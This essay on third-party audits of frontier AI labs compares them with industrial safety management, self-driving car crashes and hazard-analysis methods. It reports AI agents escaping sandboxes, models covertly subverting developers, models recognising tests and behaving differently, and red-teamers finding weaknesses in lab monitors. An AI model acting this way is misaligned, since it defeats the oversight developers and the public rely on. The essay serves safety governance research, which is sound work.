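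Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. If all six work full time, that is about 500 person-days (6 people × 4 months × 21 working days), compared with a guideline of 28 for certifying a high-risk company with 5,000 workers. The comparison is limited because Apollo is studying one difficult question, while a certifier has to cover a whole management system.

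METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding success. Within the agreed limits, METR can set its own priorities and examine saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a further study of the monitors.

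Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after training, and what those tests leave out. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make models safer, but an assessor whose job is to help the client fix its product isn't acting as an auditor.

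The publication terms vary. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce can't make public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

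Several researchers objected that the assessors still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

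The restriction on conversations is the most damaging. OpenAI employees had warned about poor monitoring before the July attack, so an auditor would most want to hear from them. An employee with a similar warning today would have to approach an assessor who must then tell the company. This would probably deter many employees, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they had shared information with outside collaborators.

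Time has also limited outside audits. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. The new engagements are longer, but a single training run produces far more records than six people can read. Auditors will therefore have to rely on AI tools to check AI, and they will need to test those tools on cases where they already know the answer.

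### Which assessments examine management

The table sorts the main outside assessments of 2026 by what they examine.

| Assessment | What it examines |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release | A model |
| METR on OpenAI's largest training run | A model during training |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models and their safeguards |
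| Apollo at OpenAI | Models, and the controls meant to catch them |
| METR's attacks on monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI | A control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own tests |
| SecureBio and METR on Anthropic's risk reports | The company's reasoning about risk |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices |

Outsiders can test a developer's safety controls directly, much as they would test a relief valve. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company's own engineers had missed. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result.

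Only the last row clearly covers a company's management in the sense of ISO 45001. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

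METR has also tried a periodic review of several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and it intends to repeat the review on a schedule, regardless of product releases. But METR could disclose private information only with the participants' approval.

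METR's position at Anthropic looks like the second level on Brundage and colleagues' scale, except that METR is financially independent of Anthropic, which they expect only at the third level. OpenAI's agreements are harder to place. They go beyond the first level by giving access to unreleased models and training records, but the questions are narrow and leave most of the company unexamined. Both companies have still moved faster than the law has required, though either could end its arrangement without breaking any rule on audits.

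### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed writing safety cases for its training runs. Developers have usually concentrated their safety checks in the weeks before a release, but the incidents of 2026 showed that a model can do harm earlier, so a developer also needs an argument that the training itself is safe enough. OpenAI describes the new outside assessments as complementing its safety cases.

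Apollo's assignment shows what such an argument might contain. Apollo will assess the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's monitors have a 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. If a model made ten attempts, the chance that the monitors would miss them all is about 3 per cent (0.7^10). If it made only two, the chance is 49 per cent. A clean record is therefore good evidence only against frequent attempts. If the monitors have a blind spot, their chances of catching each attempt aren't independent, and they could miss all ten. The new weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in October make this more than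 a theoretical possibility.

A company is less likely to argue towards a conclusion it has already reached, as happened in the Nimrod's safety case, if an outsider tests each claim. But the company's safety case still goes out of date when it changes the monitors or gives the model new tools.

### Whether the science is good enough

Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, thinks that people are discussing audits before anyone knows how to measure what the audits would need to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she accepts that third parties can usefully verify claims. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour because its training taught it to pass such tests. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute.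 She wants them to publish much more of their evidence first, so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

The objection is strong against any audit that would certify a model as safe. Nobody can calculate how a model will behave in a situation its testers didn't think of, whereas a pressure vessel has a known bursting strength. An official-looking certificate could give people more confidence in the model than the evidence justifies.

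One reply is that evaluators can improve their methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and recommends ways to design tests that validly assess newer systems. The advice is useful, but it comes from a company that will be judged on those tests, and better design doesn't by itself solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

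A better reply to Cotra's objection is that much of what an auditor would check needs no new science. She can find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and whether the filters it described were switched on. She could also have asked for a demonstration and discovered in an afternoon that nothing would automatically stop an agent like the one that escaped at OpenAI in September. The objection therefore applies much more to judgements about a model's intentions than to checks on whether a company keeps its promises.

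The dispute over redactions is harder to resolve. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and a shortened one to the public. That would help directors act, but it wouldn't give outside scientists the evidence Cotra thinks they need to work out what a good audit is. Anthropic's redactions in November concerned that kind of evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that embedded assessment has no agreed standards, and an industry standards body is under discussion. Brundage and colleagues favour a nonprofit that would also audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. A body that the developers ran alone would more closely resemble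 the chemical industry's association, which never expelled a member from Responsible Care.

If the science is as immature as Cotra believes, such a body would be unwise to standardize technical tests now, because developers would train models to pass them. It could start with rules that don't depend on the science, such as whether auditors may interview any employee in private, how long a company may take to request redactions, and who chooses the auditor. METR proposed private interviews and timely publication in October 2026. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements that require its approval for many conversations.

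## How far the industrial evidence applies to AI, with self-driving cars as the nearest case

Outside audits of frontier AI developers are too recent for anyone to know whether they reduce harm. Self-driving car companies are the closest comparison with a longer record. Like frontier AI developers, they build systems that learn from data and can fail in ways their engineers didn't expect. But they test these systems on public roads, where regulators, insurers and accident investigators have long experience of judging safety.

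### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

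The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. It then didn't brake hard because Uber had reserved emergency braking for crashes that braking could prevent entirely. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and Volvo's might interfere with each other.

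Uber had technical reasons for these choices, but they left the operator as the only safeguard. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Finding that many violations with so few checks should have suggested that the rule wasn't working.

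Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Uber knew jaywalkers were a hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for them. A working safety management system would have recorded the hazard and made someone responsible for it. It would also have required Uber to assess the risks before removing the second operator, just as the chemical plant should have assessed its cheaper ingredient.

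A count of deaths would have given little warning. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, which Claims Journal (2020) describes as the first in which a self-driving car is believed to have killed a pedestrian. By the method used earlier for refineries, 50,000 trips without a death rule out only risks above about 1 in 17,000 per trip. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, that limit is one death every 187,000 miles. American roads have about one every 80 million miles, so Uber's record was consistent with a car hundreds of times as dangerous as ordinary traffic.

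Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people in each car again, installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away, and switched Volvo's emergency braking back on. It also set up a safety department independent of the engineers. According to Uber's own simulation, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

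The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system with the same four components that airlines use, which Uber expected to take until 2024. Claims Journal reported that by August 2020 Uber had also published a framework for a safety case and set up an independent advisory board. A few months later, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora. The NTSB closed its recommendation in 2024, but BTW Media (2026) points out that the closure doesn't prove how the original organisation would perform today.

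The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* claims that a complete safety management system would have addressed all the issues that made the testing risky. The Uber crash alone can't establish this. Even with such a system, Uber might have assessed the removal of the second operator, recorded the risk and gone ahead anyway to get more cars on the road.

Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test. Federal regulators only invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment, and didn't evaluate those they received. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require these assessments and evaluate them, but NTSB records still show no federal risk-management requirement for testing. UL 4600, an industry standard then being drafted, concentrated on finished vehicles,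 but the Tempe car was a prototype. Checks on AI models just before release likewise don't cover the testing of unfinished models.

### What Cruise did not tell its regulators

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate the cause, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. The manoeuvre was a safety measure, meant to get the car out of traffic after a crash.

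California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not disclosed the full details (KQED, 2023). Cruise's staff had meant to show regulators the whole video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this, and they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, criticized the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024). The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, but found that nobody had intended to mislead regulators (Axios, 2024).

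In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is more serious than what the law firm Quinn Emanuel had concluded. The firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) pointed out, and its report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The prosecutors may have had better evidence, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about reviewers that a company chooses for itself. To its credit, Cruise published the firm's report and attached a copy to its filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

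The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fine, because it took the company's driverless cars off California's roads. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. An American developer needs no comparable permit to train or test a frontier model, so a regulator that learns of a similar omission has much less power to respond quickly.

### Waymo's audits and crash rates

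Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes its results and lets outsiders examine its processes. In 2025 it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and the work of the remote staff who assist its cars. Such an audit examines how Waymo builds its argument that the cars are safe and does not measure how often they crash.

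Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same cities. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Both studies had authors from Waymo, but people outside the company file the insurance claims, and federal rules have required developers to report crashes since 2021. Waymo therefore has less control over its count than a factory has over its injury log.

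Deaths are harder to compare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025. Its engineers also keep changing the software, so that total covers many versions, most of which are no longer in use.

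Injury rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these violations came after a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. A safety management system should find and correct such a hazard before a child is hurt, but in this case an outsider had to report it.

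Nobody has measured what the audits or management systems contribute to any of these results. Waymo might have the same crash rate without an auditor. Comparing it with Uber and Cruise wouldn't isolate the effect of audits or management systems, because the companies also differed in their sensors, software, routes and budgets.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a safety outcome with duties on management. The government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they require. These offences would probably cover conduct like Cruise's. The government expects to bring the full scheme into force in late 2027, so there are no results yet.

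### Rules on outcomes and rules on management

Coglianese and Lazer argued that the right kind of rule depends on how well a regulator can measure the harm and how much the regulated firms differ.

| | Harm is easy to measure | Harm is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike | Rules on outcomes or equipment | Rules on equipment |
| Firms vary | Rules on outcomes | Rules on management |

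A power station's sulphur dioxide is fairly easy to measure, so a regulator can set a limit and leave the method to the operator. Bacteria in meat are harder to measure because nobody can test every piece, and meat plants differ too much for one set of equipment to suit them all. American regulators therefore require each plant to work out where contamination could occur and how to control it.

Self-driving cars fit the left-hand column better as their mileage grows. Frontier AI fits partly in both columns. The owners of computer systems can often detect and count break-ins by AI agents, so a rule on outcomes is feasible for that harm. But a regulator can't readily measure how much a model has raised the risk of a biological attack, because an attack may not happen for decades, or may happen without anyone tracing it to a model. Under the test, rules on management or equipment suit that kind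 of harm better.

The choice between those two is not clear-cut. Frontier developers are few and do broadly similar things, which favours specific technical rules, such as disconnecting certain tests from the internet. But their customers use the same model to write software, give medical advice and design experiments, and each use brings different hazards.

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) concluded that this variety calls for management rules. Their title compares two ways of restraining AI. A guardrail stays in one place, so engineers need to know which stretch of road is dangerous. A leash lets a dog explore new ground while its owner keeps hold of it. Similarly, a management rule lets companies develop new uses of AI but requires them to look for hazards and respond as they appear.

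Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that management rules need vigilant regulators with the skill to judge what companies do. Coglianese and Lazer had already warned that the further a firm's interests diverge from the public's, the more closely a regulator has to check its plans. Under a voluntary safety framework, the developer does this checking itself.

### How AI differs from older hazards

A comparison between two technologies can be useful even when they differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found that many of these lessons didn't depend on close similarity, and that it is useful to learn when a policy that worked for nuclear technology would probably fail for AI. The same approach suits the industrial evidence, because each difference between industry and AI may strengthen the case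 for one way of securing safety commitments and weaken it for another.

Chemical engineers have catalogued most of the ways a pressure vessel can burst, and the law lists dangerous chemicals by name. AI has no comparable catalogue, and few people writing one would have thought to include agents filling a dormant German wiki with posts. This favours a management system, which requires people to look for new hazards and investigate near misses, over a target that covers only familiar harms. But it also weakens audits, because an auditor who checks every entry on a developer's list of hazards may not notice a hazard that is missing from it.

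Models also change within months, whereas a refinery may run the same reactor for decades. An audit is therefore more useful if it examines how the company handles change, including who must approve a new model for internal use and which safeguards the company retests beforehand. A zero-harm target has an advantage here because it applies to every new model without being rewritten.

Severe AI accidents, like refinery explosions, are too rare to learn much from, which is a reason not to judge either zero-harm targets or audited safety management systems by disasters. But AI developers can measure smaller failures much more easily than refineries can. If a developer runs a model 300,000 times under the same conditions and it never escapes its sandbox, the developer can be about 95% confident that the escape rate under those conditions is below 1 in 100,000 (3/300,000). No refinery could start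 up its plant that often. Measured outcomes can therefore be more useful for AI than for most older hazards, as long as the model behaves the same way outside the test.

An AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching. The car industry had a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring emissions on ordinary drives. That models may recognise tests is a reason to give less weight to test results and more to monitoring of normal use. It is also a reason to audit more closely how a developer responds to the monitoring results. Factory workers may also be more careful during an inspection. Surprise visits help with that,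 but surprise tests are harder to arrange for a model that can recognise an artificial task.

Frontier AI has few leading firms, and they compete hard. The small number should help auditors get to know each company well, and it makes the kind of peer pressure INPO uses among nuclear operators more feasible. But an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its income, and researchers will never have thousands of audited and unaudited developers to compare. Competition weakens voluntary commitments of both kinds. In one model of technology races that Hatz describes, spending on safety can even raise the overall risk by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to check whether a developer uses better safeguards to reduce risk or to release models earlier.

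The people most at risk in a factory usually work there. They know the hazards, can refuse a dangerous job, and may cost the employer money if they are hurt. AI developers' staff bear little of the risk their products create. That makes AI more like chemical pollution than like accidents inside a plant, and members of Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical firms. This weakens the case for trusting a developer to run its own system without outside enforcement. Counts of harm should also be somewhat more reliable for AI than for factory accidents, because the victims don't depend on the company for their pay.

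### Industrial hazard analysis at AI developers

Established industries have methods for finding hazards before accidents happen, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI developers. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions with experts and forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Without one, a company can't be confident that its safety case covers every significant risk.

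Analysts in aviation, rail and car-making use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, such as stopping a training run, they ask whether harm could result from not taking it, taking it when it is dangerous, taking it too early or too late, or continuing it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for reasons any of these might happen.

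The incidents described so far fit these categories well. Uber's car didn't brake when it should have, and Cruise's car pulled over when that was dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff stopped an agent's training run about two hours too late. Accidents are easier to classify afterwards, so the fit doesn't prove that STPA would have predicted these incidents, but STPA's questions are at least the right ones.

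Mylius applied the method to a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for its own research. He inferred from a diagram that managers might delay a shutdown because of competitive pressure, and that security staff might lack the authority to overrule them. Tests of the model alone could not have revealed these risks. Later reports that OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of warnings about monitoring describe a similar problem.

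The method can be slow, and developers may object that it would delay their work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and the engineers judged the benefit in hindsight, so it is better evidence that the method takes a manageable amount of work than that it prevents serious harm.

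Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined STPA with two other methods to study a generic AI developer, which they based on public safety frameworks, laws and risk reports. They assumed that the developer already monitored its coding agents, restricted their access and had people review their work, then looked for ways people could still lose control of what the agents did to the company's software.

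One of the methods, called STECA, checks whether a planned organisation is complete. It revealed about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents described technical controls in some detail but often left out who was in charge. They didn't identify who assesses catastrophic risk, reports incidents, maintains the rules on access, or has the authority to pause or restrict a model. They named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Developers may have assigned these jobs internally, but an auditor with only the public documents couldn't check whether anyone was doing them.

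The third method, FRAM, is used to find ways normal work can gradually become unsafe without anything breaking. Staff may add exceptions to the access rules, switch off alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but they all reduce the margin of safety. A new model can also make the monitors out of date immediately, because staff adjusted them to the previous one. Reviewers who read an agent's explanation along with its code may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

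Uber's experience makes this kind of drift more believable. The NTSB reviewed research and found that people are very poor at monitoring automatic systems for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. If the same holds for code review, people will supervise a better agent less carefully, though the research came from aviation, shipping and industrial control rooms.

The main limitation is that FRAM depends on observing how people really work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work is supposed to be done. They had no incident histories, alert volumes or review times, so they did not rank the hazards or estimate how likely each one was. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and acknowledged that other analysts might reach different results. FRAM also assumes that nothing in the system is deliberately trying to get round the controls,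 which may not hold for every AI agent.

One proposal is for developers to regularly disclose figures such as the share of agents' activity that monitors cover, the time between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. A designated auditor would see the full data, while the public would see only a summary because the details could help an attacker. These figures would change long before any disaster, as traffic speeds do on Swedish roads.

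A wider review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), covers the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to reducing the risk. It sorts the problems by whether experts lack a scientific consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what experts agree on. The distinction matters to an auditor, who can reasonably criticise a company for ignoring an agreed practice but not for failing to solve an open scientific question.

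According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. Under these standards, a company is expected to define a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for a short list. The ways people might misuse it also depend on the prompts and tools they give it. The review found that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses, so an auditor may have no list to check.

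The review identifies where research is needed but doesn't propose solutions or measure how much harm each problem causes. To keep its scope manageable, it left out monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. These activities failed at Uber and Cruise, and they are the ones for which Carlucci and colleagues most lacked data.
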